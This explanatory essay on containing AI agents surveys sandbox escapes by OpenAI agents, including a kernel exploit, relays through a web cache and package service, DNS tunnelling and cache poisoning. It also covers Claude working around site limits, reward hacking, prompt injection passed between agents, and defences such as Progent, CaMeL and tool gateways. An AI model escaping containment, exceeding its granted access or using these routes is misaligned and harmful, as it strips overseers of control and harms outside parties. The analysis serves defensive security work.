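Hayum and colleagues contrast agents with ordinary software on four points. Ordinary software follows explicit logic written by a programmer, so the same input gives the same output, whereas an agent's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers and can vary from run to run. Investigators can trace a software failure to particular lines of code, but they can't trace an agent's failure to particular numbers. A compromised program usually leaves evidence, while an agent may produce work that looks legitimate but is subtly wrong. Engineers can repair a line of code and test the repair, but after retraining a model they can't easily confirm that the fault is gone or that the repair holds in other settings.

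An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, makes a similar distinction. Autonomous systems have existed for a long time, but most followed a known set of rules.

Failures are harder to trace to a cause in agents than in earlier technologies. The SEC identified the server that failed at Knight and the change that had broken the code, and it judged that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event. Anthropic could not find a single cause in training for its models' biased reasoning.

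The argument that agents are harder to control is less convincing for specification, because software engineers have never had full specifications for ordinary programs either. No one exhaustively tests a large program. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, described how programmers struggled to anticipate every condition a program would meet, and how changes to software often introduced new problems. Agents are still harder to specify than ordinary programs.

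The most important difference between agents and earlier technologies seems to be how completely they can be repaired. A patched computer is no longer vulnerable to the flaw the patch fixes. Anthropic's later models were less likely than Mythos 5 to take severely harmful actions in a simulated exercise, but they still did so in some runs. This progress is like that of a safety campaign, which reduces harm without eliminating it.

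An operator can partly avoid the problem by specifying the agent's surroundings. A sandbox is ordinary software that engineers can test and patch whatever the model inside does. This works less well when the agent has to act outside the sandbox, for example by sending email. Organisations then have to trust what Hayum and colleagues call the system's "judgment" as well as its execution. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor quoted in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), says a single check at the start of a long task is not enough, because an agent can gain new capabilities and create new risks as it works.

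### Active search for a way round

The Morris worm, named after the student who wrote it, was the first program to spread across a network automatically. The first reports came at 9 p.m. on November 2, 1988, and by early the next morning it had infected computers at most of the major US research centres. GAO notes that nobody knows how many computers were infected. The usual figure of 6,000 seems to come from applying an estimated infection rate of 10% at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to the internet's roughly 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher put the number between 1,000 and 3,000.

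The worm could get into a machine in four ways. Two used software flaws, one guessed passwords, and one exploited computers that let each other's users in without a password. By late on November 3, researchers at Berkeley had published patches for both flaws, and by the following evening most sites were clean. The worm did no lasting damage, although experts told GAO that a few changes could have made it destructive.

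Anyone dealing with runaway agents now would recognize some of the problems people had in responding to the 1988 worm. Users did not know whom to tell. Sites that disconnected from the network stopped the worm but also missed news of the repair. More than a month later, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied patches.

Uniformity also helped the worm spread, since about three-quarters of the computers on the internet ran some version of the same operating system. Many agents likewise run on a few models. Hayum and colleagues cite an experiment called Agent Smith, in which Gu and colleagues planted a jailbreak, an input that defeats a model's safety training, in the memory of one agent in a simulated network of a million. The agents talked in random pairs, and the jailbreak reached them all after 27 to 31 rounds. If the number of affected agents had doubled every round, the fastest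 spread possible, it would have taken 20 rounds. Real networks are less uniform, so the result is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

The main difference is that the worm's methods were fixed. Once administrators had closed its four routes, it had no others. OpenAI closed the route its agents were using in early July, but they found a different one within a day of the restart. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) describes a further case on July 19. The first clean-up had left material for forging administrator credentials where any agent could read it, and another internal model found it and used it to take control of more of OpenAI's systems.

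No earlier technology tried one route after another, but human intruders always have, and security teams already plan for them. Agents are new in that the intruder may be a tool the operator started on purpose, inside the boundary, and in as many copies as the operator chooses to run.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may increase indefinitely, but they think people can deploy very capable systems without giving them enough power to cause a catastrophe. In their view, this requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

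They reject two extremes of control. One is to rely on alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI. The other is to have a person approve every action, which leads the person to approve actions without properly checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. They see many methods from other fields that fall between these extremes, including least privilege, audits, monitoring, reversible actions and circuit breakers. They also expect market forces to help, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying.

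They think nuclear power is a better analogy for AI accidents than nuclear weapons. A reactor accident hurts the country that built the reactor, so each country has a reason to regulate its own reactors, and there was no arms race in nuclear power. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single choke point. The history of encryption supports that claim.

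*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This seems right, but it leaves open whether the old methods of control will work.

The events of 2026 are a better test of the essay, and the results are mixed. Most of the missing protections were on the essay's list, which supports its case. Many of OpenAI's agents shared one login, which violates least privilege, and nothing stopped the run automatically. The harm was also far from catastrophic.

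Three of the essay's other claims did less well:

- It locates the risks of AI mainly in deployment. The Hugging Face attack came from a test inside a developer.
- It argues that a system which behaves badly in minor tasks will face immediate shutdown and redesign. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access in May and let the activity continue.
- It predicts that agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue a single goal over a long period will be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended settings. OpenAI's agents were both, since they broke into another company while failing at their tasks.

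The reactor analogy is also weaker when the system is on a network. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's safety measures but suffered much of the harm when they failed. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss industries in which companies shifted the harm from poor safety onto others, and they recommend regulation there. Agents may be another such case.

### The incidents as ordinary security failures

Horatau goes further and argues that the incident had little to do with AI. He blames the shared package service. The first message board required no hacking, because any place where every agent can read and write can serve as one, even if nobody intended it to. Engineers have struggled with sandboxes for more than 30 years, and browser makers now assume that theirs will fail and add further barriers behind them. He argues that OpenAI built an environment that was unfit for hostile code and then used it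 to run a model trained to find vulnerabilities.

Others in the industry agree. Jason Keirstead, of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to the package service was "entirely unnecessary" (*OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*). Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off" (quoted in Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*). Klonick, a law professor, argues that OpenAI had an interest in presenting its control failure as evidence of how powerful its models are. On that view, the models got out because "someone left the door open", and the evidence points to an ordinary firm cutting corners.

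Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects more narrowly to the word "rogue", which it says treats agents as people and hides the issues that matter. It does not claim that the incidents were routine, and it also reports researchers' calls for a slowdown.

Klonick's description fits the Anthropic and Meta incidents, where the connection was open. It fits the OpenAI incident less well, because the agents used previously unknown flaws. She also wrote in July, a month before OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports. Horatau had read OpenAI's report, and his criticism of the design holds whether or not the flaw was new.

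But a well-known kind of fault can become more dangerous when a program inside the system is searching for it. Knight's broken code did no harm from 2005 to 2012 because nothing in the firm's systems went looking for it. Many organisations have similar old faults, forgotten passwords and unchecked settings, which usually cause no harm. An agent with a reason to search for them makes harm more likely.

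How often agents act against real targets varies a great deal. Models broke into real systems in about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic first reviewed, whereas about one in 12 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's challenge involved actions against real people or organisations. At the first rate, a break-in is unlikely in any one run, but a company that does millions of runs could still see many.

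In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR calls a focus on securing test environments alone a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months and will try their hardest to find holes. This is plausible, though browsers have survived decades of increasingly skilled attackers, and developers can use AI to find holes too. Cotra's disagreement with Horatau is partly about whether engineers can close holes as fast as new models learn to find them, not about whether OpenAI's sandbox was badly designed. Nobody has good data yet on whether engineers can keep up.

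Casey Newton, who writes the Platformer column and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks developers are responsible for what their models do even though they do not fully control them.

### Differences of kind and of degree

Agents' speed, general use and the asymmetry between attackers and defenders look like differences of degree from earlier technologies. Trading software was already faster than agents are, and computers were already general-purpose. Defenders can also narrow these differences by limiting an agent's permissions or by getting access to equally good models.

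Agents, like all software, can be copied easily, which makes them fundamentally different from nuclear material. This is an argument against controlling finished models as if they were plutonium, but not much of one against controlling the chips used to train and run them.

Agents seem to differ in kind from earlier tools in two ways. Developers cannot confirm that they have removed a fault from a model, and an agent can look for routes that nobody gave it. Control is still possible. Employers cannot inspect or patch their staff either, and they control them with locks, audits and limited authority. But those methods were designed for people, who are few, slow to train and can be deterred by the threat of prison, so they may work less well on agents.

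How much the search matters depends on how capable the agents are. The agents of 2023 also ran in loops, but they mostly got stuck. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra recalls that six months before the attack, the typical publicly documented case of reward hacking was a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Her personal forecast is that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Hayum and colleagues think agents may soon be able to persist with no human in charge, which would require them to pay for their own computing and evade shutdown.

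Hyper-evolution, the remaining feature on Suleyman's list, makes past success at containment a poor guide to future success. The Morris worm did not change as it spread. A sandbox that contains one AI model may not contain its successor six months later, so operators have to repeat the test with each new model.

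## Isolating an agent from other systems

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) splits the risk from an agent into the likelihood of a failure, which training mainly reduces, and the damage a failure could do, which isolation mainly reduces. The possible damage has grown because operators keep giving agents more access. In May 2025 Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, but a year later such access was routine.

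### Containers and virtual machines

The kernel, the core of an operating system, separates running programs, or processes, by giving each its own memory and controlling which files it may open. A container extends this separation to a group of processes, which can access their own files and network connections but not those of processes outside the group. Containers start quickly and only slightly reduce an agent's usefulness, since it can still install software and run tests. They protect well against accidents, such as a command that deletes every file it can reach.

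All the containers on a machine share its kernel, so a single kernel flaw can let a program out. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* summarizes this as "Containers don't contain." On July 19, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to escape a container and take over the machine running it. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, notes that OpenAI had rebuilt the package service earlier that month without patching the flaw. A sandbox can also leak information that its operator leaves readable. According to CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, early versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview searched for credentials in the information that Linux exposes about running processes.

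A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor divides the real hardware among several virtual machines. An agent that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. Virtual machines use more memory than containers and start more slowly. Their weak points are the hypervisor and the simulated screens, disks and network cards it provides.

*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a test in which the security firm Trail of Bits had OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber try to escape an off-the-shelf virtual machine. The agent escaped often enough that the tester concluded such machines cannot hold a capable agent. Even giving the machine a display added code that the agent could attack. According to a reader's comment on the post, a maintainer of the emulator said that one of the flaws was in a feature needed only for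 Windows XP and 2003.

The tester also tried Firecracker, a micro virtual machine that its designers stripped down for security. The agent froze the computer but did not escape, although the tester thought it might have with more time. Firecracker's lack of a display and old devices matters little for a coding agent, but it would severely limit an agent that has to operate desktop programs.

### Network rules

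A virtual machine with an open network connection protects its host but not other computers. Egress rules help protect those by restricting outbound traffic. The strictest rule denies all outbound traffic, which stops an agent from fetching attack tools, sending data out or contacting strangers. It also stops the agent from installing a library or reading current documentation. Most operators therefore want an allowlist, which permits traffic only to approved destinations.

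An allowlist can fail when an approved destination passes requests on to others. In May, some of OpenAI's agents were allowed to browse through a web cache, an internal service that fetched pages under central controls. They used it to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site, then ran a Google search through the relay. Green reports that in September, OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. DNS looks up the addresses of websites, and administrators often leave it open because so much other software depends on it.

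Simple misconfiguration may be a more common failure than either of these. In August, Anthropic searched recent transcripts of its internal evaluations and found that models had made use of various configuration mistakes, none of which led to a breach of outside systems. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox.

### Shared services and reachability

An agent can reach a system if any chain of permitted steps leads there, even if the rules forbid a direct connection. OpenAI's sandboxes, for example, could contact its package service, which could contact the internet. OpenAI now calls these chains "transitive paths". A designer can look for them in advance by assuming that an agent may take over any service it can contact, then checking what that service can reach.

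A shared service also connects the sandboxes to each other, because two agents with no direct connection can exchange notes if both can read from and write to it. A single writable service connected all of the roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's main message board, or about 720,000 pairs of agents.

Such a service can carry code as well as messages. One OpenAI agent replaced a trusted container image (a ready-made package from which a container starts) in the service's cache with its own version. It did this to make its assigned target run the replacement, but any other run that fetched the image would also have executed the agent's code. OpenAI found no evidence that any other run did so.

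The two agents do not have to be running at the same time. The agents that regained administrator access on July 19 relied on material that earlier runs had left in the cache. A map of the connections open at any one moment would not have shown this path.

Takashita illustrates the problem with four machines, where 0 and 1 are on one side of a boundary and 2 and 3 are on the other. At even steps, the open links are 0–1 and 2–3, and neither crosses the boundary. At odd steps, the open links are 0–2 and 1–3, and both cross. A defender who inspects the network at an even step finds nothing to block, but a message from machine 0 can still reach machine 3 in two steps. To keep the two sides apart permanently, the defender has to block both links that cross.

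Takashita proposes basing containment on the paths that exist rather than on observed traffic. In a trading application with eight planted holes, a check of the paths through the code caught all eight, while the older check, which searched for forbidden strings, caught two. Takashita both planted the holes and built the path check, so it might do worse on someone else's software. Such a check also covers only the paths its author knows about, so it would miss a path opened by an undiscovered flaw.

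Operators can avoid much of the problem by giving each sandbox its own copy of a service and erasing it after every run. This takes more storage and setup time. Operators also need to cut the copy off from the internet, or the agent can still use the copy to get out of the sandbox.

### Physical disconnection

An air gap removes the network connection. Engineers must carry in every package and update by hand, and the agent cannot use any live service. Air gaps are especially awkward for AI agents because the model usually runs on its developer's servers. To put the whole agent behind the gap, an operator would need the model's weights and the chips to run them. Anthropic's less strict default for external testers allows one outside connection, to the model's API, and keeps the API keys outside the sandbox.

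Takashita treats an air gap as a link that is open only during transfers. An inspection at any other time finds no connection, but attackers have used removable media to cross air gaps. The protection therefore depends on checking whatever people carry across.

James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali proposed a stricter design called Guillotine. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes it as an air-gapped chamber for AI models, enforced in hardware and equipped with fail-safes like those of a nuclear power plant. They argue in their abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, that existing virtualization techniques are not enough because a rogue model might study the hypervisor or the hardware beneath it.

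### The chance of a breach over many runs

Even a very reliable sandbox may fail if enough agents run in it. If each run independently leads to a breach with probability *p*, all *n* runs stay contained with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs broke into real systems, so the probability of a breach per run, *p*, was about 0.00004. At that rate, the chance of at least one breach is about 4% over 1,000 runs, 35% over 10,000 and 99% over 100,000. Reducing the chance over 100,000 runs to 1% would require a *p* of about one in ten million, more than 400 times lower. In the UK AI Security Institute's challenge, which allowed internet access, the rate was about one run in 12, so the chance reaches about 99% after 50 runs.

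Anthropic's runs were not independent, though. Four of the six breaches came from a single exercise, and all six depended on the same misconfiguration. The January incident that Anthropic found later occurred in an evaluation built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

If breaches cluster, the average is still about four per 100,000 runs, but more sets of 100,000 runs will have none. The table shows the recalculated chance of at least one breach when the six affected runs are treated as six independent events, as three, and as one.

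| What counts as one event | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each affected run (six events) | 4% | 35% | 99% |
| Each incident (three events) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| The shared misconfiguration (one event) | 0.7% | 7% | 51% |

The bottom row is probably closest to how the breaches happened, but nobody can estimate a rate well from one event. The count also leaves out the January incident, and some of the test environments behind the rate had an open connection. Properly sealed environments should do much better, though the data cannot show by how much.

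A breach can also be more likely when runs depend on each other. OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries, so later agents could build on what earlier ones had found. A developer that tested the same sandbox against one agent at a time would underestimate the risk.

### Independent and correlated layers

The same reasoning applies to layers of defence. Suppose a sandbox has three layers, each of which fails in one run in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in one run in a million, so the chance of a breach over 100,000 runs is about 10%. Now suppose that in one run in 1,000 the agent also finds an administrator's password that opens all three. The breach rate rises about a thousandfold, and a breach over 100,000 runs is nearly certain. A fourth layer would hardly help if the same password opened it.

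OpenAI's layers had a weakness of this sort. On July 9, an agent took full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it as designed, but it got around them through the package service. Anthropic concluded in August that it had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

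Layers are less likely to fail together if they work in different ways. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models attacked infrastructure less than 1% as often when they ran with the harness and instructions of its commercial coding product. If Anthropic's breach rate fell a hundredfold, the 99% chance of at least one breach over 100,000 runs would drop to about 4%. But this layer depends on the model following its instructions, so it can supplement a sandbox but not replace one.

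### The laboratories' new isolation rules

On July 20, OpenAI began requiring every workload in the research environment where the incident started to run in a micro virtual machine, at first with no outbound network access. Its longer-term rules bar high-risk agents from reaching the internet directly or through another service. Those agents may use only a cached internet service, and only for workflows that need it. Separate network controls at the sandbox and across the wider cluster of machines enforce these limits, and further controls aim to stop an agent from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses.

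Anthropic set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests into stronger sandboxes. It also asked outside testers to confirm that a sandbox is sealed before every evaluation. As part of this check, the model under test examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the attempt, which takes place without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is a sensible way to find holes before thousands of runs begin, but it relies on the model to report what it finds.

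The August rules allowed tests with internet access if monitors could reliably detect and stop an agent that exceeded its limits. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has since gone further and cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around site restrictions, both in tests and in the company's internal use.

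### Whether sandboxing is sufficient

Green evaluates other people's arguments on this question. He thinks the known incidents may be "just the tip of the iceberg", because outside investigators keep finding traces of agent activity on public websites. Excursions have also continued, and the DNS case came about two months after OpenAI tightened its network rules. He adds that OpenAI researchers have shown that models will spread self-replicating prompt injections, which are planted instructions that get each agent to pass them on. Nobody has yet seen one of these injections outside tests.

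Green's examples need different fixes. OpenAI could have fixed the kernel flaw with a routine patch. But DNS requests and planted instructions travel through channels that operators leave open because agents need them, and a stronger virtual machine doesn't close those channels. Sandboxing therefore seems most promising for an agent that needs nothing from outside, such as one solving a self-contained programming problem. It cannot be enough for an agent whose job is to send email or buy things.

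Isolation also makes tests less informative. An isolated test cannot show how an agent treats real websites or the people who run them, and Anthropic would not have seen Claude submit real forms if the web had been a simulation. Recorded copies of websites help only partly, because they cannot respond to actions the recording doesn't cover. A model may also detect that its environment is artificial, which makes it harder to tell how it would behave elsewhere. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

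A badly planned sandbox can make an agent more likely to try to escape. OpenAI's sandbox did this on May 8 by blocking files that a task needed. Anthropic now asks testers to check that each challenge is solvable. Testers should do this from inside the sandbox, with the network rules in place.

Removing web access from tests does not constrain agents in ordinary use, where Claude also worked around site restrictions. Many of those agents need the live web to be useful. CoSAI treats limits on an agent's authority as equal in importance to the sandbox.

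## Limiting what an agent's tools may do

The coding agent from earlier needs its package registry and email account to do its job. A sandbox that leaves those connections open does not filter out harmful emails, so the operator also needs rules about what the agent may do with each tool.

The usual starting point is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs. This rule is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software because an agent's task changes with every request. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of an email-sending tool. An agent needs the tool to send Alice an update, but when the user only wants a summary of unread mail, the tool mainly adds a risk of leaking data. Permissions broad enough for every task are too broad to stop attacks. The right permissions can also change partway through a task, for example when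 the agent learns which address belongs to the team.

Some agents are given all their tools in every session, whatever the task. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) studied one example, OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that always offers at least 15 tools. To summarise a document, the agent used one tool out of 15, which they call a 15-fold excess. That ratio doesn't account for how dangerous each tool is, so an unused note reader adds as much to it as an unused shell.

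### Confused deputies and prompt injection

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to read the payroll files could ask the company's agent to read them, and the agent might do so because its account has access. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends that the agent carry the requesting user's authority as well as its own, so that a tool permits only what both the user and the agent are allowed to do.

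Limiting an agent to its user's authority does not prevent the confused deputy problem that prompt injection creates. A model receives the user's request and the material it reads as one stream of text. The software developer Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of that stream and ignore them in another. For example, the coding agent might open the inbox to find the team's address and read a stranger's message asking for a copy of the project's settings. If the model treats the message as an instruction, it sends the settings from the company's own account. The limit does not stop this because the developer is allowed to email anyone.

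Podala Narasimha describes a rule of thumb, popularised by Willison and formalised by Meta, that serious harm usually requires a session to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send data out or change something. The coding agent has all three. Its operator could supply the team's address in advance and remove its access to the inbox, but the agent would still read strangers' code and documentation from the registry.

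Developers also train models to resist injected instructions, and filters can catch some of them. Willison objects that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is a failure in security, because attackers keep trying until they find the other 1%. The designs below therefore put the decision about what tools may do outside the model.

### One email through a permission check

Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI*, describe an arrangement in which the agent only proposes actions. A gateway outside the agent holds the passwords and uses them only for actions it has approved. Suppose that the coding agent has finished its work, but the stranger's message has led it to add an outside address to its summary email. The call might pass through such a gateway as follows:

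1. The model outputs a request to send an email, with two recipients, a subject and a body. The harness passes it to the gateway.
2. The gateway compares the tool and its arguments with the policy. This task permits the email tool, and the policy allows messages to addresses in the company directory. Any other recipient needs a person's approval.
3. One recipient is outside the directory, so the gateway holds the call.
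4. The developer sees the exact recipients and text, and refuses. The agent receives an error with the reason and sends a new request with only the team's address, which the gateway allows.
5. The gateway records both requests, the rule that applied to each, and the developer's decision.

Approval has to cover the exact action. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, note that the final action can differ from the approved plan, and that circumstances can change before it is carried out. In their design, approval yields a single-use permission for one fully specified action. In each of 100 trials, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same permission, and exactly one succeeded. They also state that such a check cannot establish that the request reflected what the person wanted, or that there is no other way to produce the same effect.

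Because people who get constant approval requests tend to stop checking them, a good policy has to settle most calls without asking.

### Rules for each tool

Shi and colleagues built Progent, which applies rules to tool names and arguments. A rule might allow the email tool only when the recipient is the team's address. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

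Writing such rules by hand for every task is impractical, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. The model may have just read a hostile email, so Progent uses a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. A change takes effect automatically only if the new policy allows no calls that the current policy does not. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. In the tests, only 6% of changes were expansions.

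Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four settings: an office workspace, Slack, banking and travel. AgentDojo plants attackers' goals in the material the agent reads, and pairing these goals with the tasks gives 949 combinations. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the number of tasks completed.

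In that test, the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore did not apply, and the 1.0% rate depended on the model drafting sensible rules. The first draft, written before the agent had read anything hostile, alone lowered the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that hostile text could cause an update to loosen those policies. The solver addresses the second problem if someone carefully reviews the expansions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent does not stop attacks that use only permitted actions, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

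### Permissions attached to data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tracks where each piece of data came from. It builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and plans the actions, while a quarantined model reads untrusted material and has no tools. Instructions in a hostile email can mislead the quarantined model but do not reach the privileged one.

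DeepMind's researchers pointed out a gap in the split. If the planner asks the quarantined model for the team's address, a hostile email could make that model return the attacker's address instead. The agent would still send an email as planned, but it would go to the attacker.

CaMeL closes the gap by having the planner write a short program, which a special interpreter runs. The program might read the inbox, ask the quarantined model for the address, and send the summary to that address. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it, and anything derived from the value inherits the label. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against the policy. The address came from an inbox that strangers can write to, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user, unless the address is on a trusted list.

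CaMeL completes fewer tasks because its planner has to write the program before seeing any of the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the drop on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. Success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The design probably suits coding agents poorly, since they decide what to edit only after reading the error messages.

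On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The researchers had switched off the policies on data, so this reduction comes from separating the two models. Success rates against undefended models varied widely. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5 may resist only the attacks in this benchmark, because every frontier model tested against stronger, adaptive attacks has sometimes failed.

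The remaining 0.2% came from messages between agents. One agent treated a text as untrusted data but passed it on as part of a request, which the next agent trusted as its user's instructions. CaMeL's guarantee for each agent therefore does not extend to the team. Sending data through a separate channel stopped all the attacks in the benchmark but lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by about three more points.

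CaMeL also checks calls one at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that requires every incident ticket to be closed or escalated before the work ends. No single call breaks this rule, so checking calls individually cannot enforce it. The paper's extension to CaMeL checks every path through the planned program before any of it runs, but it may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

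### Learned permission sets

Sidik and Rokach's system, AgentWarden, is designed to learn which tools each type of task needs. It shows the agent only those tools and blocks the rest. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for finishing the task and penalties for unused tools and blocked calls.

The learned part failed in production testing. It came to offer only one tool, a memory search, for every type of task, so AgentWarden fell back on fixed rules. The penalty for unused tools probably encouraged this, since an agent with one tool can leave at most one unused.

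AgentWarden reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo only from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach say this is because the attacks arrive in tool outputs, while AgentWarden governs tool calls. But Progent also governs tool calls and stopped most of the attacks it faced, so that can't be the whole explanation. A more likely reason is that AgentWarden mostly controls which tools an agent has. An attacker who wants the agent to send an email needs no extra tool if the task already involves email.

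### Observe, propose and act

Podala Narasimha sorts tools by how much they can change. Observing tools can only read. Proposing tools prepare a change for a person to review, such as a pull request, which asks colleagues to accept an edit to the code. Acting tools change the system directly. In a live system, an agent may observe and propose freely, but it needs approval to act and may not delete anything. In a development environment, it may also act freely but needs approval to delete.

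The tiers are easy to understand and rely on reviews that software teams already do. They work less well for tools with no natural way to propose an action, although an email tool could save drafts. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements, so it is unclear how much harm the reviews would prevent.

| Design | What the rules depend on | Attack success on AgentDojo tasks, without and with the defence | Main weakness |
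|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Tool names and arguments | 39.9%, 1.0% | Attacks that stay within the permissions |
| CaMeL | Where data came from and who may read it | 12.9%, 0.2% (teams of agents, data policies off) | Fewer tasks completed |
| AgentWarden | Which tools each type of task needs | 90.3%, 88.9% | Attacks that use a tool the task needs |
| Observe, propose, act | How much a tool can change | Not measured | Relies on careful reviewers |

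The undefended rates differ so much because the researchers used different models and attacks, so the table does not give a fair ranking. Still, it suggests that checking the details of a call matters more than shortening the list of tools.

### The AgentDojo replay

Ali and colleagues also used AgentDojo. They tested how much two simple rules could do without a model judging the tool calls. One rule lets an agent send things only to destinations that the user named or the organisation's directory lists. The other allows high-risk actions, such as deleting a file or changing a password, only if the user's request contains a matching word.

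The gateway was tested on the tool calls that AgentDojo lists for carrying out each task and each attack, not on live agents. Only 588 of the 949 combinations of task and attack could be judged, because AgentDojo lists no calls for the attack in 340 of the others, and in the remaining 21 the attack only visits a web page. The gateway blocked 523 of the 588 attacks (88.9%) and allowed every call needed for 91 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The attacks it was shown to block make up 55% of all 949 combinations.

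Of the attacks it could be judged on, the gateway blocked about 99% in the workspace and banking settings, but only 75% in Slack and 66% in travel. The attacks it missed used legitimate destinations. In one, the agent sent a phishing link to a real colleague. Five of the six tasks it wrongly obstructed involved inviting someone whose address appeared only on a web page.

A replay assumes that the agent always obeys the attacker, so it cannot show how often a real model would. It also cannot show what an agent would do after the gateway refuses a call. Ali and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the gateway refused at least one of its listed calls, but a live agent might reach the same goal through other calls. That possibility is worth taking seriously because OpenAI's agents found a new route within a day of losing the old one. Allowing the right calls also does not prove that an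 agent would finish the user's task.

Stricter rules also refuse more legitimate requests. In a separate test on 2,000 artificial requests, Ali and colleagues' main setting blocked about 75% of attacks and refused 5% of legitimate requests. The strictest setting blocked 99.9% of attacks but refused 90% of legitimate requests. The exact rates mean little outside that test because the researchers designed both the attacks and the rules.

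### The undecidability argument

All these systems can fail, and it is unclear whether anyone could prove that an agent is safe. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that no general procedure can decide whether a program will do harm.

The reasoning relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Suppose a procedure called Harm could correctly determine whether any program will do harm. For any program *Q* that does nothing harmful while it runs, such as a long calculation, we could write a new program that runs *Q* and, if *Q* finishes, deletes a hospital's records. The new program does harm exactly when *Q* finishes, so Harm could also be used to determine whether *Q* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so Harm cannot exist.

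The argument is sound, but it only rules out a procedure that is always right about every possible program. A checker could still return "unknown" for the programs it can't settle and block them. People can also prove things about one particular program, especially a small one designed to make proof easier. A large language model is not such a program, but the software that carries out its tool calls could be.

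### Proving properties of the layer around the model

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove that the software layer between a model and the world never carries out a forbidden action. Their proof assumes that the model may request any action at any time, so it does not depend on predicting what the model will do.

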